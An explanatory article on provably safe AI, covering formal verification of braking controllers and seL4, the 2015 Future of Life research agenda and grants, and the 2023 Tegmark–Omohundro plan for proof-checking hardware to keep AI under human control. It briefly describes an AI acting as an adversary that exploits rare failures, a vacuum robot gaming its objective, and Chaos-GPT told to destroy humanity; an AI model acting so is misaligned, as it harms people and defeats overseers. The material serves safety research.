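# Provably safe AI: the proposals of 2023 and 2024 and the verification goal of 2015

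## What a proof about a machine establishes

Provably safe AI is a line of research that aims to prove mathematically either that an AI system cannot do certain things or that the probability of it doing harm is below some limit. Researchers published the best-known proposals in 2023 and 2024, and a widely signed research agenda had set a similar goal in 2015. All of this work draws on formal verification, a branch of computer science that engineers have applied to operating systems, compilers and robots.

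Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement in every case allowed by a description of the system. Both the description and the requirement are written in a formal language, which has rules exact enough for a computer to follow. The requirement is called the specification, and it states what the system must or must not do. The proof also rests on environmental assumptions, which are whatever the theorem takes for granted about the world in which the system runs. A proof checker, a small trusted program, then confirms each step of the proof. The theorem always has the form "if the assumptions hold, the system meets its specification", and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) states it that way for AI agents. For a machine that moves, the description has to cover physical surroundings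 as well as code. The 2024 proposals call a description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings a world model.

Each time a team drives a test car at a barrier, it gets evidence about one speed on one surface with one set of tyres. A proof can cover all of the infinitely many speeds between 9 and 10 metres per second, but it applies to a description of the car and road, while the test uses real ones. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) write in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that tests can reveal bugs but never show that none remain, whereas verification can show that a model has no bugs but not that the model is realistic.

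### A car that must stop

For example, a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) straight towards a stationary obstacle. The specification is that the gap between car and obstacle stays above zero. The assumptions are that the brakes begin to act at most 0.5 seconds after the obstacle comes into view, that the car does not speed up in the meantime, and that the brakes then slow it by at least 5 m/s² until it stops. The theorem is that an initial gap of more than 15 m is enough.

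During the reaction time the car covers at most 0.5 × 10 = 5 m, so more than 10 m remain when the brakes start to act. A car that slows at a constant rate $b$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/2b$ before it stops, which here is 100/10 = 10 m. The car therefore stops in time if it brakes at exactly 5 m/s². The proof must also cover stronger or uneven braking, which the assumption permits.

Write $g$ for the gap, $a$ for the actual braking at any moment and $b = 5$ for the guaranteed minimum. Now define a margin, the gap that remains minus the distance the car may still need:

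$$m = g - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

While the car brakes, $g$ falls at the rate $v$ and $v$ falls at the rate $a$. The margin therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -v + \frac{va}{b} = v\left(\frac{a}{b} - 1\right)$$

Since $a$ is at least $b$ and the car does not roll backwards, this rate is never negative, so the margin never shrinks. The margin was above 10 − 10 = 0 when braking began, so it stays above zero. The gap is at least as large as the margin, so the gap also stays above zero, which completes the proof.

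A condition that holds at the start and survives every later step is an invariant, and much of the work in verifying a machine goes into finding one. Mitsch and colleagues used the same invariant, a gap larger than $v^2/2b$, for robots that steer along curves and make a new decision every fraction of a second. Their machine-checked theorem, with its terms regrouped, allows the robot to accelerate only if

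$$g > v\varepsilon + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \frac{(v + A\varepsilon)^2}{2b}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the longest delay before the next decision and $A$ is the greatest acceleration possible during it. With $A = 0$ and the car's numbers, the formula gives 15 m. With $A = 2$ m/s² it gives 17.35 m. The assumption that the car does not speed up while it reacts looked like a formality, and it was worth more than two metres.

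Because such a formula uses letters instead of specific numbers, one proof covers every choice of numbers. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) applies this idea to a braking controller. Its single proof covers infinitely many design variants and holds however the ordinary driving software picks its actions. This is useful for AI because that software may be a neural network that nobody can analyse line by line. A proof can also show that a rule is no more cautious than it needs to be. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) does this for a published rule on following distances between cars, by proving that any shorter distance permits a collision.

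### The same theorem on a wet road

If rain halves the car's deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the car still needs 5 m to react but now needs 100/5 = 20 m to brake, 25 m in all. If the obstacle is just over 15 m away, about 10 m remain when braking begins. The square of the speed at impact is about 100 − 2 × 2.5 × 10 = 50, so the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, with half its original kinetic energy.

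The proof contains no mistake. One line assumes that $a$ is at least $b$, but on the wet road $a/b$ is one half, so the margin shrinks instead of holding. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to a road where the brakes are this weak.

An engineer could assume weaker braking in the theorem. Mitsch and colleagues suggest choosing $b$ to match the braking that the current terrain allows. With $b = 2.5$ and a gap of 15 m, the formula requires a speed below 7.5 m/s. This helps, but somebody still has to know that 2.5 is right, and on ice it would be too high. They also describe a monitor that compares sensor readings with the model while the robot runs and triggers a fallback, such as stopping, if they disagree. The fallback may come too late for the car on the wet road. If poor grip first shows up when the car brakes, the car needs 20 m to stop and has only 10 m left.

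Software proofs have assumptions of the same kind. *What the Proofs Assume* lists those for seL4, a small operating-system core with one of the best-known correctness proofs. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. If a cosmic ray alters the memory, the guarantee no longer holds. seL4's developers rightly see the list as a gain, because a reviewer can concentrate on a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code.

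### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

Suppose now that the road is dry and the brakes work as well as promised. An object appears 16 m ahead, and the car stops at least 1 m short of it. A lorry is following 5 m behind at the same speed. Its driver takes a full second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², so the lorry needs 22.5 m to stop. If the car uses its full 15 m, the lorry has only 20 m and hits the car from behind. This happens even though every assumption about the car held and the car met its specification. The specification covers only obstacles ahead, so a car that never left its parking space would also meet it.

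There is no single correct repair. Mitsch and colleagues proved four versions of "the robot does not collide", which differ in what they require of the robot and of everyone else. The last column below applies their formulas to the car at 10 m/s, with a pedestrian who moves at up to 2 m/s, takes up to a second to react and can decelerate at 2 m/s² or more.

| Version | What the robot must do | What it may assume about obstacles | Gap needed |
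|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | Never touch an obstacle | They do not move | 15 m |
| Passive safety | Never touch an obstacle while moving | They have a known top speed | 20 m |
| Passive friendly safety | The same, and leave others room to stop | Their reaction time and braking also have known limits | 23 m |
| Passive orientation safety | Avoid what its sensors cover, and stay within the area they cover | The same as for passive safety | 20 m for visible obstacles |

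Passive safety permits the robot to stop in somebody's path. The friendly version requires another three metres and prevents that, provided the other party makes an effort to stop. Passive orientation safety can still hold when something hits the robot from behind, so the definition deliberately includes the gap in the car's specification. That may be fair on a road with lanes, where the driver behind is usually to blame. The researchers also proved that their robots could reach a waypoint and cross a junction, which rules out a robot that stays safe by never moving.

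A proof checker will accept any of these. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, warns in *The Proof* that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated", which may differ from what the author meant.

### Finding a proof and checking one

The hard part of the braking proof was thinking of the margin $m$, because no rule produced it. The rest was school calculus that any patient reader could check. Proofs are generally harder to find than to check. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of standard logic, whether a proof exists. A program can try all possible proofs in order of length, but the number of possible proofs grows rapidly with length. To check a finished formal proof, a program only has to confirm that each step follows by a permitted rule. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years. Xena's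 *FLT* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI model at Anthropic finished writing out a proof of it in a form that a computer can check.

That form was Lean, a proof assistant, which is software in which people or programs write definitions, statements and proofs for a machine to check. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives its library of already verified mathematics, Mathlib, as his main reason for using it. The slides *Lean*, from the site of its chief architect, Leo de Moura, give a small example. A number $n$ is odd if some whole number $k$ gives $n = 2k + 1$. To prove that 3 is odd, the user supplies $k = 1$, and Lean accepts the proof. If the user supplies $k = 2$, Lean rejects the proof at once, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. To prove that the square of every odd number is odd, the user has to find the corresponding whole number for the square, $2k^2 + 2k$, and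 the remaining algebra is routine.

Users seldom write every step of a proof themselves. They call tactics, small programs that search for part of it. According to Lean's reference manual, each tactic must produce a complete proof of its part, which a minimal program called the kernel then checks. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false one. One therefore needs to trust only the kernel, regardless of whether a human or an AI carried out the search. The kernel is also small enough for outsiders to write their own version. According to *What is the kernel?*, a determined amateur could do this.

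The kernel is still a program, and it has had bugs. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 28 July describe one that let a malicious program get a proof of a false statement accepted, and every other statement follows from a false one. The developers fixed the bug in that release. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have it, but Lean's notes on another fix describe a bogus proof that nanoda had accepted as well. Lean's Kernel Arena publicly tests rival checkers on valid and invalid proofs. The seL4 developers think a checker error is much less likely to cause trouble than a wrong assumption about hardware. That is probably right for proofs written in good faith. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with possibly malicious ones and gives stricter advice for them. It recommends writing the theorem statement separately in a trusted file, then using a tool to confirm, with more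 than one checker, that the submitted proof establishes that statement.

### What to ask of a guarantee

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research systems that coordinate several servers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16. After more than eight months, they had found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, though similar unverified systems had many there. Three systems are a small sample, but the bugs can be grouped under the questions that a reader should ask about any guarantee.

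Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, where the proof's assumptions did not hold. One system's proof assumed a network that neither loses nor repeats messages, but its code sent them by a method that allows both.

Two bugs were gaps in the specification. In one system, the specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once, so a duplicated message could violate a guarantee that users might have thought they had.

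The last three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could let incorrect programs pass. Software can also fail in parts that no one submitted for checking. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes how an AI agent ran a verified file-compression library about 105 million times on hostile inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found a crash in a file reader for which no one had written a theorem, and a memory error in the underlying Lean software that every such program relies on. Mathematics has a similar problem, which Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses. According to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes from that post, OpenAI released 290 AI-written results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

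## The verification priority of 2015

From 2 to 5 January 2015, some 80 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, hosted the meeting. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the institute's page on the meeting, describes its aim as finding research that would help people enjoy the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. The agenda came out of this meeting and was written by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook; Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the president of the host institute. An open letter with the same title accompanied the agenda.

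The letter came out in January 2015, although its web page now carries the date 28 October 2015. Galef announced it for the institute on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). On the same day CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reported more than 70 signatures in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The October date probably comes from a later rebuilding of the website, since it also appears on the institute's press release about its first grants, Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015), whose text is dated 1 July and mentions that the letter appeared in January. An early version of the agenda by Russell and colleagues is marked as last updated on 23 January 2015. *AI Magazine* printed the final text in its Winter 2015 issue, where Russell and colleagues put the number of signatures at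 nearly 7,000. The letter's page now shows 11,251.

Those signatures are weak evidence of support for proofs in particular. The letter recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and leaves the details to the attached agenda by Russell and colleagues. It mentions formal methods once, in a list of fields that also includes economics and philosophy. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun signed it, and so did Steve Omohundro. Eight years later, he and Tegmark argued that people can control advanced AI only through proofs.

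### Four headings

The agenda also covers economics, law and ethics. Its computer-science part has four headings. The table below applies each one to the braking car from the previous section.

| Heading | Research question | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | How can engineers prove that a system has certain formal properties? | Does the braking rule keep the gap above zero? |
| Validity | How can they ensure that a system that meets its formal requirements has no unwanted effects? | Does a car that obeys the rule cause crashes behind it? |
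| Security | How can they stop unauthorised people from manipulating the system? | Can an attacker send false commands to the brakes? |
| Control | How can people keep meaningful control once the system is running? | Can a human driver take over in time? |

Russell and colleagues go through the headings twice, first for systems of the near future and then for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They define verification slightly more broadly than formal verification, as any method that gives "high confidence" that a system will satisfy formal constraints, but both of their examples of success are projects built on proofs.

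### seL4 and HACMS

A proof about an AI program guarantees little if another program on the same computer can overwrite its memory. The agenda therefore starts with the software underneath the AI program, which it calls the substrate. Its first example is seL4, the operating-system kernel from the previous section, which controls programs' access to memory and devices. The kernel's developers wrote a formal specification of what it should do and proved that the C code does only what the specification permits. The proof rules out whole classes of error, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

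In the 2009 paper that the agenda cites, Klein and colleagues report that verifying the seL4 kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of C, took about 20 person-years. Roughly 11 of those went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The total works out to about 435 lines per person-year. The team also wrote the code and the proof together, which is much easier than verifying a program written without a proof in mind.

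The second example is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Its researchers set out to build vehicles that hackers could not take over. According to *The HACMS program*, they assumed that the hardware is correct and that an attacker knows the whole design, including all the source code, but has no physical access to the vehicle. The programme concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can launch them against many vehicles at once.

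HACMS teams worked on pairs of vehicles. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that every researcher had access to an open-source quadcopter, while only Boeing's engineers could work on the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. Researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and the engineers then applied them to the helicopter. On both aircraft, seL4 isolated the parts of the software from each other so that a fault in one could not spread to another. A second group did similar work on ground vehicles, including an autonomous heavy transporter, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*.

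A red team of professional hackers attacked the vehicles before and after this work. At first, they could easily take over the aircraft. In a later exercise on the helicopter, DARPA gave them access to the part of the onboard computer that handled non-critical jobs such as the camera. After six weeks, they had not reached the flight controls. The red team found numerous vulnerabilities over the whole HACMS programme, but the exercises support Fisher's claim that systems built with formal methods can be significantly more secure than the norm.

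Most of these results came after January 2015. The agenda cites a 2012 paper for HACMS, so the programme was still a promising experiment at the time. The verified software also did not learn from data, and its requirements concerned things that programmers know how to define, such as which component may write to which memory. Researchers would need more than a larger version of this kind of verification to prove that an AI agent acts safely.

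### Components, surroundings and learning

The next step in the agenda is to verify the design of the AI system itself. Russell and colleagues think this is most promising for systems made of separate components whose guarantees combine. Suppose the car's vision component is guaranteed to report any obstacle within 0.3 seconds, and the brake controller is guaranteed to apply the brakes within 0.2 seconds of a report. Together these guarantees establish the half-second reaction time that the braking proof assumed. Each team can then prove its own part without analysing the whole car. AI textbooks already divide an agent into such modules, for example one that estimates the state of the world and another that chooses actions. Russell and colleagues write that the field lacks the formal "algebra" to describe and compare designs for more complicated agents, with layers that overlap or reason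 about their own reasoning.

The vision component's guarantee is the hardest to prove because it depends on the car's surroundings. Programmers know how the machine running ordinary software behaves, but a robot's designer knows its surroundings only in part. One option in the agenda is to prove that the system acts correctly given the information it has. For the car, engineers would prove that it brakes whenever the vision component reports an obstacle ahead. This proof is useful and doesn't require a model of the road, but it gives no protection against an obstacle that the component fails to detect.

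When designers do not know a system's environment in advance, they often let the system learn about it, so they have to verify something that changes. The best guarantees available in 2015 were probably approximately correct bounds, which come from statistical learning theory. Under such a bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a rule learned from $n$ random examples will be wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases, where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small.

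The simplest such bound takes only a few lines. Suppose a learner chooses from a list of $H$ possible rules and finds one that fits all $n$ examples. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases fits one random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and all $n$ with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. There are at most $H$ such bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits everything is below $He^{-\varepsilon n}$. This is no more than $\delta$ if

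$$n \geq \frac{\ln H + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

A neural network with a million adjustable 32-bit numbers can represent up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ rules, which makes $\ln H$ about 22 million. To guarantee at most one error in a million cases, the formula requires about 22 trillion examples. This is what Russell and colleagues mean when they object that meaningful guarantees need "prohibitively large sample sizes". Real networks usually do far better than this crude count suggests, but their past performance doesn't guarantee that they will continue to do so.

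The derivation also assumes that the examples are independent and that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, a weakness that more data would not fix. If a car learns on dry roads, the bound does not apply in the rain. Where the bound does apply, it limits the share of errors but not which cases go wrong, so a car's few errors might all involve children. For agents that learn by trial and error, the known bounds mostly covered a single agent of simple design that could observe everything relevant.

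The agenda mentions partial programs as a way to limit what can go wrong. The designer fixes the structure of the agent's behaviour and leaves only certain choices to learning, so learning cannot change that structure. The researchers still conclude that "much remains to be done" before anyone can be confident that a learning agent will meet its design criteria in realistic conditions.

### Two ways for a verified agent to fail

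Under the heading of validity, Russell and colleagues give the form of a verification theorem: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." An agent with such a theorem can still turn out badly in two ways. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world and the agent may violate the requirements ψ, like the car on the wet road, or the agent may satisfy ψ and people may dislike the result.

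The agenda illustrates the second case with an example from the textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container. Its best strategy is to pick up the dirt, dump it on the floor and pick it up again. After ten rounds with the same 50 grams, the robot has cleaned up 500 grams, but the floor is no cleaner than after the first round. A proof that this robot maximises the dirt it collects would be correct. The agenda proposes specifying a clean floor instead of dirt collected. This is a better goal, but a robot could still score well on it by locking everyone out of the room.

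The two kinds of failure can overlap, because sometimes the specification ψ is harmful only because the assumption φ is false. The car that stopped correctly and was hit by the lorry behind it is an example. The crash counts as a false assumption if the designers had written "nothing follows closely" into φ, and as a bad specification otherwise. In practice, someone therefore has to review φ and ψ together.

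Russell and colleagues write that "it is not possible to verify the specification", that is, to prove that it is the right one, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to compare it with. Such a definition would be another specification, open to the same question. Engineers can still find many mistakes by testing a specification on examples or by proving that it has consequences they expect, but they cannot show by proof alone that it is right. The agenda adds that in software verification, writing a correct specification is often harder than writing correct code.

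In its long-term part, the researchers expect this problem to grow as systems become more powerful. They consider a formal goal containing an entire body of law. Even a literal version was far beyond the methods of 2015, and it would work badly because legislators rely on people to interpret the law with common sense. They suggest that a system might instead infer what people value by observing their behaviour. This could produce a better ψ, but ψ would then be learned, and learning had only weak guarantees.

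### Three demands for the long term

The agenda sets three verification tasks for very capable systems. One is to extend the theory of components to entire systems. Russell and colleagues argue that if researchers understood well how guarantees combine, even very large systems could have certain kinds of safety guarantee. The claim is limited to certain kinds because properties like "no component writes to another's memory" combine easily, but "the system does no harm" does not.

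Another task is to verify systems that modify or improve themselves, perhaps many times in a row. The researchers point to an obstacle that follows from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Suppose an AI agent acts only after proving, in some formal system $T$, that the action is safe. It must now decide whether to hand over to a more capable successor that will follow the same rule and use the same $T$.

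1. The agent cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because it cannot predict what a more capable agent will think of. It needs a general argument: the successor will do only what $T$ proves safe, so whatever it does will be safe.
2. This argument has a hidden premise, namely that if $T$ proves an action safe, the action really is safe. The agent has to prove the premise, and $T$ is the only system it has.
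3. Now take an action that $T$ can prove to be unsafe, such as driving into a wall at full speed. If the premise holds, $T$ cannot also prove this action safe. But an inconsistent system, one that contains a contradiction, proves every statement. So $T$ must be consistent, and a proof of the premise in $T$ would give a proof in $T$ that $T$ is consistent.
4. Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system with checkable rules and enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. If $T$ is consistent, the agent therefore cannot prove the premise. If $T$ is inconsistent, the agent can prove it, but it can prove every action safe as well.

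The agent could accept a successor that uses a weaker system, one whose reliability $T$ can prove, but each generation would then have to reason with a weaker system than the one before. The obstacle prevents the agent from trusting in general whatever its successor will prove, though $T$ may still be able to prove facts about a particular program, for instance that the successor's code can never disable the brakes. Russell and colleagues write only that formal methods fail here when used "in the obvious way", and that nobody yet knew whether the problem could be overcome.

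The last task is to link functional specifications to physical states of affairs. A functional specification describes what a system should achieve, such as stopping in time, but whether the system achieves it depends on physical things such as brake pads, water and rubber. The researchers observe that formal verification is often difficult to apply to physical systems, especially those not designed with it in mind, and they call for a general theory of the link. They hope such a theory would let engineers show rigorously that a system cannot take certain kinds of action. The agenda does not describe the theory. This is the most ambitious item on the list, because the short-term approach of proving only that a system acts correctly on its own beliefs cannot rule out a physical outcome.

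### Doubts about the cost

The institute also issued a longer companion to the agenda, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. It repeats most of the agenda's text on verification and adds two doubts. The first is that standards and good practice in software engineering may turn out to be a better route to confidence in large AI systems than formal verification. The second is that, even if proofs would be best in the long run, superintelligence might become feasible while verification is still "prohibitively expensive" for the teams closest to building it.

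The figures for seL4 help explain the second doubt. At the same rate, verifying a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years, and a team in a race would be unlikely to wait for that. The estimate is crude, since tools improve and not every line needs a proof, but a tenfold improvement would still leave 230 person-years.

For this situation, the survey proposes more modest work on the most dangerous kinds of bug. These include errors that appear only in runs larger or longer than ordinary tests, errors that depend on the hardware, and errors that disappear when a programmer uses a debugging tool to find them. Its suggested remedies include programming languages that stop with an error when a number grows too large to store, and better quality control for popular machine-learning libraries. None of this would prove a theorem about an AI system, but it would be within a team's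 resources and could be adopted late in a project, which is seldom true of proofs.

### Where the money went

Elon Musk gave $10 million for research along the lines of the agenda, and on 1 July 2015 the institute announced 37 grants. Verification stood first among the computer-science topics in its call for proposals. It did not come first in the budget. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists every grant, and three have verification in their titles:

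- André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the researchers behind the robot proofs in the previous section, received $200,000 for faster verification of AI-based cyber-physical systems, meaning machines that software controls.
- Alex Aiken of Stanford received $100,813 for verifying "deep mathematical properties" of AI systems.
- Ramana Kumar of Cambridge received $36,750 for applying formal verification to reflective reasoning, the subject of the Gödel obstacle.

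Together these three grants come to $337,563, about 5% of the $6.7 million total for the listed grants. Russell's project on aligning the values of machines with those of people, which the agenda would class as work on validity, received slightly more than all three combined, at $342,727. The total for verification rises to $587,563 if it includes Stefano Ermon's $250,000 grant at Stanford for methods that estimate probabilities and supply "certificates" of their accuracy.

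The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes the projects this money funded. According to the description that matches Aiken's title, AI software often keeps working tolerably well when its code contains a mistake, and tests may miss the mistake because a slightly wrong answer looks like an ordinary imperfect one. The team planned to write several standard algorithms for updating beliefs in light of evidence and to prove each one correct according to the laws of probability. Platzer's group contributed to KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion, and published work towards proof certificates that others can check independently.

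Kumar's project addressed the problem of the self-improving agent. Logicians had proposed partial ways around the Gödel obstacle, but only as proofs on paper. Existing proof software did not support the necessary self-reference well. Kumar planned to build toy agents that use the logicians' proposals to reason about changes to themselves.

The institute also funded research that took the opposite view. Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA received $196,650, more than Aiken and Kumar combined. He argued in the project description that formal proof is the wrong tool for self-improving systems, for three reasons. Proofs rest on idealised assumptions that describe the real world inaccurately. Agents that rely on proofs run into the logical obstacle and gradually lose trust in their successors. Finding a change that is both worthwhile and provably good takes either extraordinary foresight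 or an impossibly long search. Steunebrink proposed that a system should instead make many small, reversible changes, test each against experience, and drop those that do badly. This avoids the need for a proof before every change, but it works only if dangerous changes become apparent early enough for somebody to reverse them.

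## The 2023 argument that only provable systems can be controlled

In July 2016, a year after the institute announced its grants, three engineers took up the same problem from the side of formal methods. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI makes it hard to supply what a verification tool needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a precise requirement. *Communications of the ACM* printed a revised version, *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, in July 2022. The engineers list five difficulties:

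1. The environment is hard to model. On a busy city street, it may be impossible even to list all the variables that matter. An engineer could allow for every conceivable movement of other drivers, but the tool would then report countless crashes that could never happen.
2. Requirements are hard to specify. It is unclear what a mathematical specification of "recognises pedestrians" would look like.
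3. Learned components are hard to model. A neural network is large and non-linear, and it may change again whenever new data arrives.
4. The tools are too limited. Most of them answer yes-or-no questions, while a self-driving car combines software, continuous motion and people whose behaviour is partly a matter of chance.
5. Engineers have no method for building AI systems that are correct by construction. They would have to choose the training data and the structure of the network so that the trained component has the desired property.

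Seshia and colleagues propose a principle for addressing each challenge. While running, the system should monitor the assumptions it relies on, and engineers should keep collecting data to improve the model of its environment. Learned components need explanations of their outputs and abstractions simple enough for verification tools to handle. The tools should use random sampling and produce quantitative results as well as yes-or-no answers. Design methods should combine checks before operation with checks during it.

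The 2023 proposal is to write requirements for the whole system instead of the learned component. For example, the requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to write down and doesn't mention pixels or pedestrians. But a proof that the car meets this requirement still has to assume something about how often the vision component misses an object, so part of the difficulty moves from writing the specification to justifying the assumptions.

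### Why testing and training are not enough

In *Provably Safe AGI*, a talk at MIT on 7 May, Omohundro (2023) called existing methods for aligning AI with human wishes important but too "soft" to give hard guarantees. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In September, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that the only way to guarantee human control of AGI is to build it so that it provably meets formal requirements.

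Tegmark and Omohundro start from the premise that the danger comes from an adversary. Suppose a program fails on one input in a trillion. Ordinary users may never come across that input, and a test of a million random inputs will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who can study the program may find it and use it every time. The attacker could be a malicious person with a powerful AI system or the AI system itself. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that tests are necessary but can only show that problems are present.

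Tegmark and Omohundro object to training on similar grounds. AI companies use human ratings of a model's answers to make harmful answers rarer. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues that if training weakens a behaviour without removing it, some prompts can still bring it out. Training also restricts only people who use the model as trained. After Meta gave academics access to a language model in 2023, somebody leaked it within a week. An anonymous hacker turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity.

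These are good reasons to doubt that training and testing can ever give certainty. They don't show that either is useless, and Tegmark and Omohundro call both valuable. The dispute is over whether anything less than certainty is enough against an opponent more intelligent than its designers.

### From proofs to locked hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provably compliant system" for hardware, software or a social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification. The software kind is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 doctoral thesis. Each program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy certain requirements, and the computer checks the proof before running the program, so the guarantee doesn't depend on whether the program's author was honest or human.

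Provably compliant hardware applies the same rule to devices. The paper's examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, an aircraft that will not fly into buildings, and a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, that will not run a program without a valid proof. The rule is enforced by a "provable contract", which is secure hardware that checks a proposed action against a formal specification and blocks it if the check fails. A "provable meta-contract" governs how people may write or change contracts, for instance by a vote.

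A machine that makes DNA to order shows how these parts depend on each other. A customer's AI system submits a sequence with a proof that the sequence meets the machine's safety rules. The contract chip checks the proof and only then lets the machine start. If someone opens the case, sensors detect it and the chip erases its cryptographic keys, without which the machine will not run. Anyone who wants to loosen the safety rules has to satisfy the meta-contract first.

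For a program running on it, such a chip acts like a law of physics. Tegmark and Omohundro compare non-compliant code on compliant hardware to a perpetual motion machine. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk that December, Tegmark (2023) stated the aim more strongly, saying that harm should be impossible according to the laws of physics. The comparison to physics works for a program confined to the chip, but a proof about the chip itself needs a model of real materials and attackers, and critics have concentrated on that part of the plan.

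The paper also applies the scheme to a terrorist group that wants to release an engineered virus. The AI system that designs molecules would not produce an unproven design, the GPUs would not run an uncertified program, the DNA machine would not fill the order, and the drones would not take off. The group would have to get past all of these barriers, so a mistake in one contract need not let the attack succeed unless the others share it. Tegmark and Omohundro would apply the scheme first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

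### Who writes the proofs

Proof-carrying code takes four steps: discover a good algorithm, write the specification, write code that meets it, and prove that it does. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and leave the rest to machines. They gave seL4 as an example of what people had achieved by hand, with enormous effort.

Tegmark and Omohundro are optimistic about provably safe systems because proofs are much easier to check than to find. A checker for the formal language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python. Under their proposal, AI may write the program and its proof, but people must write the checker.

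Splitting a task into parts makes the search for a proof much shorter. If a proof has $2n$ binary symbols, there are $2^{2n}$ candidates. If an AI system can split the task into two independent lemmas of $n$ symbols each, it searches only $2^n + 2^n$ candidates. For $n = 20$, this reduces the number from about 1.1 trillion to about 2.1 million. Choosing the right lemmas takes mathematical insight, and Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to help with this.

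In 2022, a system from Meta proved 82.6% of Metamath theorems. Tegmark and Omohundro thought theorem proving was on the verge of a revolution, and this part of their forecast has held up well. AI has since written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is far beyond anything they could cite at the time.

### Thirteen challenge problems

Much of the plan did not exist in 2023, and the paper lists 13 research problems that its readers could work on.

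| Area | Challenge problems |
|---|---|
| Software | Automate formal verification; collect a large database of verified programs; verify programs that reason with probabilities; extend verification to quantum computing |
| Neural networks | Automate the extraction of algorithms from trained networks; build a test set of networks whose algorithms are already known |
| Hardware | Develop a theory of provably compliant hardware; model tamper detection formally; build provably valid sensors; design devices that are easy to inspect |
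| Networks and institutions | Make networks of contracts robust against attack; develop provably compliant governance |
| Applications | Develop useful examples of compliant systems |

The examples in the last row include "mortal" AI, which stops working on a set date, "geofenced" AI, which runs only in permitted places, a precise version of Asimov's laws of robotics, and a guarantee that each program can access only what it needs for its job. Another example, throttled AI, needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. A regulator would issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them to its chips. If the tokens expire quickly, the regulator can shut down the system by no longer issuing them. This is one of the most practical ideas in the paper, because the chip only has to check tokens and its specification doesn't have to define harm.

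The hardware problems are much harder. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attack. In one attack they mention, researchers hid a tiny capacitor in a chip design, and a rare instruction gradually charged it until it opened a back door. Sensors are another problem, because a contract that relies on a camera can fail if the picture is false. They suggest comparing several sensors, which makes deception harder but does not prove that it hasn't occurred.

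### Turning a network into a program

Tegmark and Omohundro expect to replace large neural networks rather than verify them directly, since their inner workings look too messy. In their view, a network's strength is that it can learn. A small change to any of its numbers changes its error slightly, so training can improve millions of numbers little by little, whereas a small change to a Python program usually breaks it. But once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary software might run it equally well.

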